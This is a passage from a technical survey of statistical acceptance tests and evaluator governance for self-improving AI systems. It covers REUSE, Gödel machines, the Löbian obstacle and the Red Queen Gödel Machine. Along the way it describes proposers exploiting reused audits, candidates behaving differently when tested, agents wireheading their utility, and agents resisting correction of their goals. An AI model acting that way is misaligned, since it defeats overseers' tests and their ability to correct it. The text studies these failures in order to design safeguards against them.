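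REUSE applies this idea to promotion decisions. Once the proposer's development data and random choices are fixed, each possible history of decisions determines the incumbent and the next candidates, with no other input from the audit. Comparing those candidates with that incumbent is an ordinary, valid test. The actual run follows one of these histories, so if no comparison in any of them gives a false promotion, the actual run has none either.

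Let *K* be the number of candidates per round, and suppose that *p* promotions have occurred before round *t*. The promotions could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. The number of possible histories is therefore

C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds from *t* − 1. This number stays manageable because a strict rule promotes rarely. A run with no promotions has only one possible history, however long it lasts.

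Each comparison uses a sign test, which counts only the tasks where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. Let *M* be the number of such tasks and *n*<sub>+</sub> the number that the candidate wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each of these tasks with probability at most 1/2. The chance of so many wins is then at most

P(Bin(*M*, 1/2) ≥ *n*<sub>+</sub>),

the probability of at least *n*<sub>+</sub> heads in *M* fair coin flips. The candidate passes if this probability is below the limit for its comparison. If several candidates pass, the system promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

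With a total budget of *α*, each comparison in round *t* after *p* promotions receives

*δ*<sub>*t*,*p*</sub> = *α* *w*<sub>*t*</sub> *v*<sub>*p*</sub> / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>],

where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] and *v*<sub>*p*</sub> = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)]. The weights *w* spread the budget over rounds and the weights *v* spread it over numbers of promotions. Each set adds up to 1. The denominator is the number of possible histories times the *K* candidates in the current round. Adding up all the shares therefore gives at most *α*:

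Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*p*</sub> C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*<sup>*p*</sup> · *K* · *δ*<sub>*t*,*p*</sub> = *α* Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *v*<sub>*p*</sub> ≤ *α*.

It follows from this sum that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the task distribution the audit was drawn from. This theorem holds for any proposer, however capable, under two assumptions. First, the audit must be a random sample from that distribution, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. Second, once the search begins, the audit may influence it only through promotion decisions.

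Both assumptions are easy to break in practice. A model that saw the audit cases in training breaks the independence assumption. An engineer who looks at the audit scores and then rewords the proposer's instructions opens a second channel, and so does a candidate that saves notes while taking the audit. The theorem also does not cover a candidate that behaves differently when tested.

### One comparison in round ten

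Suppose the total budget is 0.05 and the proposer submits four candidates per round. In round 10, after two promotions, the number of possible histories is C(9, 2) · 4<sup>2</sup> = 36 · 16 = 576. With four candidates in the current round, that makes 2,304 possible comparisons. Each one receives

*δ* = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 2,304) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>,

or about 1.6 in 100 million.

REUSE spends half of this on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If the two versions disagree on a fraction *d* of tasks, the smallest gain that *n* tests can reliably detect is approximately

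√(2*d* ln(2/*δ*) / *n*).

With *d* = 10%, this comes to 4.3 percentage points for 2,000 tasks and 1.9 points for 10,000. In the smaller audit, the versions would disagree on about 200 tasks, and the candidate would have to win 140 of them, compared with 113 for an ordinary test at the 5% level.

The small error budget per comparison raises the required gain only modestly, because the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the budget's reciprocal. A Bonferroni correction for 200 rounds of four candidates would make each comparison's budget about 3,800 times larger, but would lower the smallest detectable gain only from 4.3 points to 3.1.

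The acceptance rule must become somewhat stricter as promotions accumulate. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that uses only promotion decisions to find random quirks of the audit set, then combines them in a candidate with no real gain. They prove that it defeats a broad class of threshold rules if the required evidence grows too slowly with the number of promotions. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every rule for pass/fail tests.

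### What false promotions cost in one experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts a location's forest type from data such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. The researchers ran each rule 30 times with different random seeds, reusing one audit set of 2,000 or 10,000 cases throughout each run. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases. The table gives average final gains in percentage points and total promotions over the 30 runs.

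| Acceptance rule | Final gain, 2,000 tests | False promotions | Final gain, 10,000 tests | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates, if it beats the incumbent | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni, 5% divided by 1,600 | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

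With 2,000 tests, nearly one in five promotions under the best-of-candidates rule was false, yet that rule finished level with REUSE. False promotions did little harm here because the worst one under that rule lost 0.89 points and the search had many rounds left to recover. A bad setting in the forest program also had no effect on the language model that proposed the next change. In a system that rewrites its own proposer, a false promotion could make every later proposal worse.

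REUSE also searched differently, so the nearly equal gains don't show that a strict acceptance rule leaves gains unaffected. Its proposer built up drafts on 20,000 development cases and submitted one to the audit only after it had shown a clear gain there. In a separate set of ten runs with 2,000 tests, it averaged 4.3 submissions per run. When a run submits one candidate at a time, the allocation formula sets a sign-test limit of about 0.6% for the first submission and about 0.0035% for a fourth submission after two promotions. The second limit is still slightly looser than the 0.0031% that the Bonferroni rule applied to every small edit. When REUSE instead tested a candidate on the audit in every round, it made only one promotion per run with 2,000 tests.

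Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni therefore probably comes from saving up changes for a few large submissions. The experiment also gives little direct evidence that the protection against adaptation was needed, since the Bonferroni rule lacked it and made no false promotions either.

The audit test did prevent false promotions. In another ten runs that let weaker drafts reach the audit, REUSE rejected all nine submissions that brought no real gain. A version that promoted every submission without testing made six false promotions, although the two versions' final gains did not differ significantly.

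### How much reuse overfits in practice

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, citing *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) and *What Fits (into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). In their own experiment, too, after 200 rounds on the same 2,000 cases, the final gain measured under the best-of-candidates rule was only 0.43 points higher than the real gain of about 7. Someone who only wants a good final program could reasonably decide that strict protection isn't worth the improvements it would block.

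However, a rule can make 75 false promotions and still overstate the final score only slightly. Once a system has found the large improvements, the remaining candidates differ from the incumbent by only a few tenths of a point, so an error of that size can make a loss look like a gain.

The worst case also becomes more relevant as proposers become more capable. Few proposers would deliberately submit random answers to extract information from an audit, but an agent trained to get high scores might find a similar method. Evidence that other proposers overfit only mildly would not rule that out. Strict protection is most justified where false promotions do lasting harm or where the proposer has reason to exploit the tests.

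### Fresh test cases for every attempt

Operators who can keep collecting test cases can avoid the problem of reuse altogether. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof requirement with a statistical test on fresh observations. The system freezes a candidate, sets the error level for the attempt, and only then draws the test cases. Attempt *k* can receive

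*α*<sub>*k*</sub> = *δ* / [*k*(*k* + 1)],

where *δ* is now the total budget. These levels add up to *δ*, so the probability of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most *δ*. The tests need not be independent of one another. Each must be valid given everything that happened before it.

With a total budget of 0.05, the tenth attempt gets 0.05/110, or about 0.045%. By the same approximation as before, a sign test on 2,000 fresh cases could then detect a gain of about 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 when the audit is reused. But ten attempts would use 20,000 cases. If the operators instead reused all 20,000 as one audit set under REUSE, they could detect a gain of about 1.4 points in round ten. Fresh cases make sense when they are easy to collect, and reuse makes sense when cases are scarce and the tests take little compute.

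The count of attempts also needs protection, because an update that could reset it to one would get a new error budget. Wu and colleagues keep the count in the protected part of the system, with the evaluator and the test data. The system has to reserve each attempt's share of the error budget before it sees any results, and failed or interrupted attempts still use up their share. Otherwise the system could stop a test that was going badly and start again without using any of the budget.

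Their experiments show that this strictness can have drawbacks. One simulated 40 rounds of changes to a numerical integration program, whose utility was the percentage of test problems it solved accurately enough.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false promotion | Final utility | Test pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
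| Screening, then tests within a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Unlike adding a proper test, adding a budget for the whole run did not help overall. In four further simulations, it cut the share of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but it also lowered final performance and required more testing in all four. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of updates that had no effect rather than harmful ones.

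Wu and colleagues also ran a short test on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, with 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the system installed it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development but won 401 test cases and lost 405, so the system kept the first. The procedure worked as intended in this run, but two attempts are too few to estimate its long-run error rate.

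A fixed lifetime budget can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from one attempt is also capped, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The effect can appear by the tenth attempt. In one of their calculations, a candidate with a modest real gain passed 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. Later attempts therefore need more test cases. Resetting the budget instead would remove the original guarantee.

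### A required gain after calibration

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also requires fresh cases, and its acceptance rule allows for an evaluator that overrates candidates. For each metric, the rule calculates a lower bound on the gain that the slower reference procedure would find:

*L* = *d̄* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − [*w̄* + √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)].

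Here *d̄* is the average measured gain over *n* audit cases, and *w̄* is the average overrating in *m* calibration cases. The error levels for these two estimates are *e* and *c*, and each square root is an allowance for chance. The calibration allowance is twice as large for the same number of cases because the discrepancy between two evaluators' paired differences can vary over twice the range.

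The system then compares *L* with the required gains and permitted losses that the tester set in advance. For candidate *j* with *R* metric tests, each of the two error levels is 3*α*/(π²*j*²*R*), so together they add up to *α* over all candidates and tests.

This rule needs a lot of data. With three metric tests and a true gain 10 points above the requirement, the paper's planning formula gives a sample size of about 85,000 cases per metric for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. The formula is conservative, so fewer cases may be enough.

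The calibration cases must also be representative of the audit. Calibration prevented every harmful acceptance in the simulation described earlier. In a further simulation, the calibration cases came from a setting where the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.05 instead of 0.25, and all 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful update. Increasing the samples to 100,000 cases each did not help, because it only made the estimate of the wrong bias more precise.

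### Allowing some false promotions

Where mistakes do little harm, operators may prefer a rule that allows a few. *PACE* limits the chance of error for each candidate, but not for the whole run. Its test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, and counts only cases where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. At the default settings, each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed sequence.

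If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the error rate above 5%.

These bets are poorly suited to small gains. The stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the cases where the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent but will usually fail. Smaller bets would help such candidates, but obvious improvements would then need more test cases.

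The *PACE* experiments used small language models to solve school mathematics problems and reused 40 test cases. When no substantial improvement was available, accepting every higher score produced 13 to 21 changes per run, and a later audit classified 72% to 100% of these acceptances as false. *PACE* accepted fewer than one change per run. In another condition, the researchers planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. In all five runs, *PACE* accepted the removal and no other change. The experiments included few runs and tested only changes to prompts.

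The guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each case. A candidate built on earlier results from those cases can break this assumption, as in the majority-vote example. *PACE* leaves this problem to experiment.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. Their rule, TRUST, sets the error level in round *t* to

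*α*<sub>*t*</sub> = *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> *B*<sub>*t*</sub> (*R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is the remaining budget, *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> the fraction to spend in this round, and *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the number of updates accepted so far. If a budget of 5% is spread evenly over 200 rounds, the level starts at 0.025%. After nine acceptances it is 0.25%, ten times higher, because one bad update among ten is a smaller share than one out of one. REUSE does the opposite and becomes stricter with each promotion.

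A language model adjusts *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> to favour promising candidates. It does so before the tests run and cannot increase the total budget, so poor adjustments waste budget but do not break the guarantee.

TRUST reuses its test cases and compensates by requiring stronger evidence from cases it has used before. The operators choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee assumes that the true bias from reuse is no larger. REUSE doesn't need such an estimate, because it restricts feedback and counts the possible histories. In tests of TRUST with two models on three benchmarks, Gao and colleagues report that 2.78% of accepted updates were worse than the version they replaced, compared with 45.59% when the system kept every update that scored higher. TRUST also had a higher average final gain than the other statistical rules they tried.

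Companies may also use rules with no statistical guarantee. *Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) describes one for a personal health assistant. The rule requires at least five test runs of each version, adequate performance, and a measured risk that is both low and no higher than the current version's. It rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky edits, so a simple rule can catch serious faults. But a fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five runs.

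### Limiting how flexible the system can become

The rules above limit how often luck decides an acceptance, but not what kinds of system the updates can produce. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can change the set of patterns it can represent. The size of this set, its capacity, affects how much data the learner needs. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples the learner could label in every possible way. A learner with a higher capacity can fit more real patterns, but also more noise.

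Their example is a classifier that draws its boundary with a polynomial curve. Each update may add one term, which may improve the fit to the available data. If nothing limits the number of terms, the classifier can eventually fit almost any finite set of examples, including the random errors in them. No single update looks dangerous, yet together they remove the guarantee that good performance on the examples carries over to new ones.

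Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible for every distribution of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the updates can reach. They therefore propose accepting a candidate only if it beats the current version on validation data by a set margin and its capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. The cap has to cover all the reachable versions together, because versions that are simple individually can have a high capacity together.

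The two-gate rule assumes that the validation data are independent of the training data and of the choice of candidate. If updates depend on earlier validation results, the operators still need fresh cases or a correction for the reuse. Capacity is also hard to calculate for an agent that combines a large language model with tools and memory, so its operators may have to set stricter limits on which parts an update can change.

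## Approving a change to the evaluation criterion itself

An ordinary acceptance test compares two versions of a system by a criterion that stays the same. Sometimes the criterion itself needs to change. Suppose engineers have judged a coding agent only by how many bugs it fixes, and now think they should also count how often its code passes security tests. They have two versions to choose from:

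| Version | Bugs fixed | Security tests passed | Score, bugs only | Score, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 80 | 60 |
| B | 75% | 90% | 75 | 82.5 |

The old criterion, which counts only bugs, favours A, and the new one, the average, favours B. If the engineers let the old criterion decide, they keep A, which is insecure. But suppose they had started with the average, and an update proposed counting only bugs. If they then let the new criterion decide, they would replace the secure version with the insecure one. The scores are the same in both cases, so the engineers can't tell from them whether a change of criterion is a correction or a mistake.

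### The evaluative lock

Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock. If the replacement must be judged by the old criterion, the change is justified only by that criterion, and an error in it can block its own correction. If the new criterion is judged by itself, almost anything can pass. For example, under a criterion that gives every system full marks, the system that adopts it also gets full marks. A third criterion could be used to decide between them, but someone has to state it, explain how it relates to the old one and say who may change it.

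A criterion has to stay fixed only during a judgement, so it can be revised later. Koch describes three ways a criterion can change despite the lock. It may drift through contact with the environment, without anyone deciding to change it. An agent may commit itself to an experience that it knows will alter its preferences in ways it can't predict. Or a system that can be copied may try out a new criterion on an isolated copy and judge that copy by the old criterion. Only the third way tests the change before it takes effect.

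Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of an AI system revising its own evaluation criterion. In current systems, designers usually make such changes, or a fixed higher criterion governs them.

The lock is less serious when only the evaluator changes. If the criterion is "correct code" and a test script has a fault, engineers can run the old and new scripts on programs they know to be right or wrong, and judge both scripts by that criterion. The difficulty arises when the change is to what should count as good, because no agreed standard remains for judging it.

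### Proving a rewrite useful by the current criterion

The simplest policy is to judge every change by the current criterion, including a change that replaces the criterion itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) develops the strictest form of this policy.

A Gödel machine starts with a program that acts in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*, which measures expected future success. The search produces pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

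*u*(switch now) > *u*(do not switch now).

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms are consistent. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but the machine adopts a new utility function only if it can prove that the change would increase utility as measured by the current one.

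This rule prevents a new criterion from approving itself, but it doesn't check the old one. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain two-bit input is "11". If a faulty sensor sent "11" constantly, those signals would still count as success in every proof, and a rewrite that damaged the sensor in this way might be provably useful.

The machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also have limited time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that many useful proofs may still be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for instance, the machine only has to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly. However, nobody has axioms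 that describe how an agent built on a large language model will perform on real tasks.

### When an agent would change its own utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would choose to change their own goals if they could. Their agents receive a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discount later steps by a factor *γ*. Let *h*<sub>*k*</sub> be the history up to step *k* and *u*<sub>*k*</sub> the agent's utility function at that step. The agent's choices depend on which utility function it uses to judge the future.

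A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the function it will have at that time:

E[Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*h*<sub>*k*</sub>)].

A "realistic" agent judges all of them by its present function, while allowing for the way its changes will affect its later behaviour:

E[Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*<sub>*k*</sub>)].

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.6 per step and that careless play after the change would earn 0.1 by the original function.

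| | Keep the original function | Change to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent's estimate | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic agent's estimate | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because the agent judges the switch by the new function and no policy can score higher. The realistic agent does not make the switch.

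An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. Such an agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and could damage itself by accident.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts acts equally well by the original utility function. Suppose it adopted a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Every observation has a positive probability in this model, so the agent's expected total utility would be lower than if it had kept its old policy. An optimal policy would therefore not make the change. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also doesn't cover tampering with the utility function's input, such as altering the chess program so that it reports wins.

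The same reasoning makes a realistic agent hard to correct. If its designers try to replace a wrong utility function, the agent judges the replacement by that wrong function and finds it worse, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will resist. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may have reason to switch the learning off. An acceptance rule has no such motives but can have a similar effect, since a rule that judges by bugs alone will reject version B every time it is proposed.

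### The limit on trusting an equally strong successor

A system that relies on proofs has a further problem with successors that reason as strongly as it does. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory *T* and takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check in advance every action the successor might take, so it needs a general argument. The successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe, and anything that *T* proves safe really is safe. For each action *a*, the second step requires *T* to prove

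(*T* proves "*a* is safe") → *a* is safe.

Löb's theorem rules out relying on a theory *T* to prove that its own safety proofs are correct. The theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves this claim, then the claim is true", then *T* already proves the claim. A theory that proved such a sentence for every claim that an action is safe would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

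The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Let *φ* be the claim "*a* is safe".

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.
2. Add "not *φ*" to *T* as an axiom, and call the result *T*′. Then *T*′ proves that *T* does not prove *φ*.
3. Adding "not *φ*" to *T* causes a contradiction exactly when *T* proves *φ*. So *T*′ has proved its own consistency.
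4. By Gödel's theorem, *T*′ must be inconsistent. Therefore *T* proves *φ*.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem in agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on its successor's future proofs being right. It can avoid this obstacle when a rewrite provably leaves every later decision the same and only reduces the computation those decisions take.

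One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. In a sequence that starts with a theory *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub> is *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that *T*<sub>0</sub>'s proofs are reliable, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same assumption about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent using *T*<sub>10</sub> can trust a successor using *T*<sub>9</sub>, but each generation can prove less than its parent, and after ten generations the sequence has no weaker theory left for the next successor.

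Making it easier for an agent to trust its successor also has risks. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that some ways around the obstacle let an agent put off a task forever. Each day the agent proves that its successor will make sure a button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor, and the button never gets pressed.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

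Current self-modifying agents mostly rely on tests, so Löb's theorem does not limit them directly. But it does mean that a system cannot prove once that evaluators as strong as its own are always right and then stop testing them.

### Letting the evaluator evolve with the system

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, argue that evaluators should change as the system improves, because scores on a fixed test approach the maximum and stop separating good versions from better ones, and because systems find ways to exploit the test. They add that some tasks have no test of their own. For example, there is no benchmark for writing a good scientific paper, but there is one for reviewing papers, because researchers can compare a reviewer's verdicts with past human decisions.

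In one of their experiments, an AI writer improved its papers against an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide any improvement.

The system keeps an archive of programs. Each contains agents that do the task, evaluators that judge such work, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all of them. The search runs in epochs:

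1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the work that depends on it. Meanwhile the search develops rival evaluators.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the frozen evaluator and its rivals on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. The evaluator with the best anchor score takes over, and the old one stays if there is a tie.
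4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. A 70% acceptance rate from a lenient reviewer is not comparable with 60% from a strict one.

To allow for small samples, the comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of its probability distribution. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 cases scores about 0.53, so it ranks below one that is right on 70 of 100, which scores about 0.62. If every estimate is within *η* of the evaluator's true anchor score, a replacement's true score can be at most 2*η* lower than the old evaluator's. The interval between opportunities to replace the evaluator doubles each time, so even rescoring all the affected work at every opportunity would add at most twice the original number of evaluations.

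This design avoids self-approval, since the scores a new evaluator gives the agents don't affect whether it is adopted. The labels are also uninfluenceable, because they existed before the search began. But the design does not remove the evaluative lock, because the criterion is still agreement with the anchor even when the evaluator changes.

### Whether better evaluators produced the gains

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluator stayed fixed.

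| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% | 100 papers, four reviewers |
| Average grade for proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders |

The programming gains are small in absolute terms, at two extra tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. On DeepSWE there is also reason to doubt that the evolving reviewer's verdicts caused the gain. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, so it could distinguish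 them somewhat, but the search had produced the winning coder earlier, after the third replacement.

More likely, work on the reviewer also improved the coder. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both roles used, or changed both roles. Chance could also account for two tasks out of 28.

The reviewers' history also shows that the anchor score can rise with little effect on what reviewers pass. Over the first three replacements, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.19 and 0.22, yet the reviewers still passed nearly everything. Because the system reuses the same anchor cases at every replacement, some of the later increases may be luck, as with any reused audit.

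The evidence from paper writing is stronger. The improved writer did better with all four reviewers, including one published by another team, where the acceptance rate rose from 12% to 43%. The two searches used similar amounts of computation. But no people read the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying a range of AI reviewers, which may not mean that it wrote better papers.

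For proofs, one of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the prover's average falls from 4.33 to 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of an existing hand-designed prover. It is still above the 3.60 scored by the prover from the fixed-evaluator search, but the standard errors on the three-grader averages are about 0.4. The winning prover also took about four times as much search. With all three graders, another prover from the same run that needed less search scored 3.73, the same as the fixed-evaluator result.

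### A change that the anchor could not justify

In the paper-writing experiment, Iacob and colleagues also changed the criterion. The reviewer from the fixed-criterion search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter this, they collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

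*p*<sub>+</sub>/2 + *p*<sub>−</sub>/4 + *r*/4,

where *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> are its accuracy on human-written papers that deserved acceptance and rejection according to the anchor, and *r* is the share of the collected AI papers it rejects.

The reviewer chosen by this formula accepted 32% of the human-written papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones, so the imbalance had nearly disappeared. But it was worse by the original criterion, agreeing with the human decisions on 80 of 100 test papers, compared with 84 for an earlier reviewer from the same run and 88 for the one from the fixed-criterion search.

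Whether it was really better depends on the quality of the AI-written papers. The formula rewards a reviewer for rejecting all the collected papers, including any good ones. The researchers believed that the earlier reviewers had been too lenient. They may well have been right, but their belief came from outside the system, and neither the anchor nor the new formula could have established it.

Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator revised on outputs it has already selected becomes more confident in its own blind spots. The change addresses this danger because the system treated those outputs as suspected errors instead of good examples.

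### Reserving the decision for an outside authority

Someone outside the system can make such a judgement openly. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what is measured. They also say that revisions to behavioural requirements need authorisation.

People also need a fixed standard when they decide whether to change the criterion, and they use their own judgement as that standard. They add information that the current criterion leaves out. For example, engineers may decide to count security after an attack on their users, even though nothing in the agent's bug-fixing scores suggested it. But people work slowly and can make mistakes. The system can reasonably suggest a new criterion but, as with ordinary updates, it should not choose the evidence for the decision.

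When a trustworthy anchor exists, an automatic rule can replace an evaluator with one that agrees better with the anchor. But people need to approve changes to the anchor itself, the weights given to different goals, the required gains and permitted losses, and the kinds of task that count. These choices determine what "better" means, so the acceptance rule has nothing further to check them against.

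### Scoring the same versions under both evaluators

Before approving a new criterion, the authority needs to know what it would change. The safest way to find out is to leave the system alone and change only the evaluator:

1. Freeze several versions, including the incumbent, an early version, and some that people already know to be good or bad.
2. Score all of them with the old and the new evaluator, using the same saved outputs so that differences between runs don't matter.
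3. Have people examine the cases where the evaluators disagree, without telling them which version produced which output.
4. If they approve the change, give the incumbent a new score under the new evaluator, and only then test further candidates.

The last step prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose the engineers in the opening example adopt the new criterion and version B together, then compare B's new score of 82.5 with A's old score of 80. The system appears to have improved by 2.5 points. Scoring both versions under both criteria gives a different picture:

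82.5 − 80 = (82.5 − 60) + (60 − 80) = 22.5 − 20.

The first bracket compares B with A under the new criterion. The second compares A's scores under the new and old criteria, so it does not measure improvement. Under the old criterion, B is 5 points worse than A. The authority should see the gain of 22.5 and the loss of 5 separately, because choosing between the criteria means deciding whether the gain or the loss matters more.

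### Replacing the reference version

Testers compare a candidate's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, the reference, to stop small losses from adding up. If the reference is replaced, losses could add up again, even if every test stays the same.

Subodh Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires a separate test, called a bridge test, for each replacement of the reference. The tester compares the proposed reference with the existing one on fresh cases. The replacement goes ahead only if, by a cautious lower estimate of the difference, any loss is no larger than a tolerance set in advance.

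Let *A*<sup>(0)</sup> be the original reference and *A*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *A*<sup>(*K*)</sup> its successors. Let *Q*(*A*) be the average quality of version *A* on one protected ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the lower estimates are valid, passing the bridge test for replacement *k* guarantees that

*Q*(*A*<sup>(*k*+1)</sup>) − *Q*(*A*<sup>(*k*)</sup>) ≥ −*ρ*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *ρ*<sub>*k*</sub> is that test's tolerance. An accepted version *A* has also passed an ordinary test against the latest reference, with tolerance *ε*:

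*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*<sup>(*K*)</sup>) ≥ −*ε*.

When we add these inequalities, the quality of each intermediate reference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*<sup>(0)</sup>) ≥ −(*ε* + *ρ*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *ρ*<sub>*K*−1</sub>).

With ten replacements at a tolerance of 0.01 each and a final tolerance of 0.02, quality may fall by up to 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12. An ability that began at 0.90 could end at 0.78 without any test failing. If the engineers had made each accepted version the new reference without a bridge test, quality could have fallen by the ordinary tolerance of 0.02 at each replacement, for a total of up to 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22.

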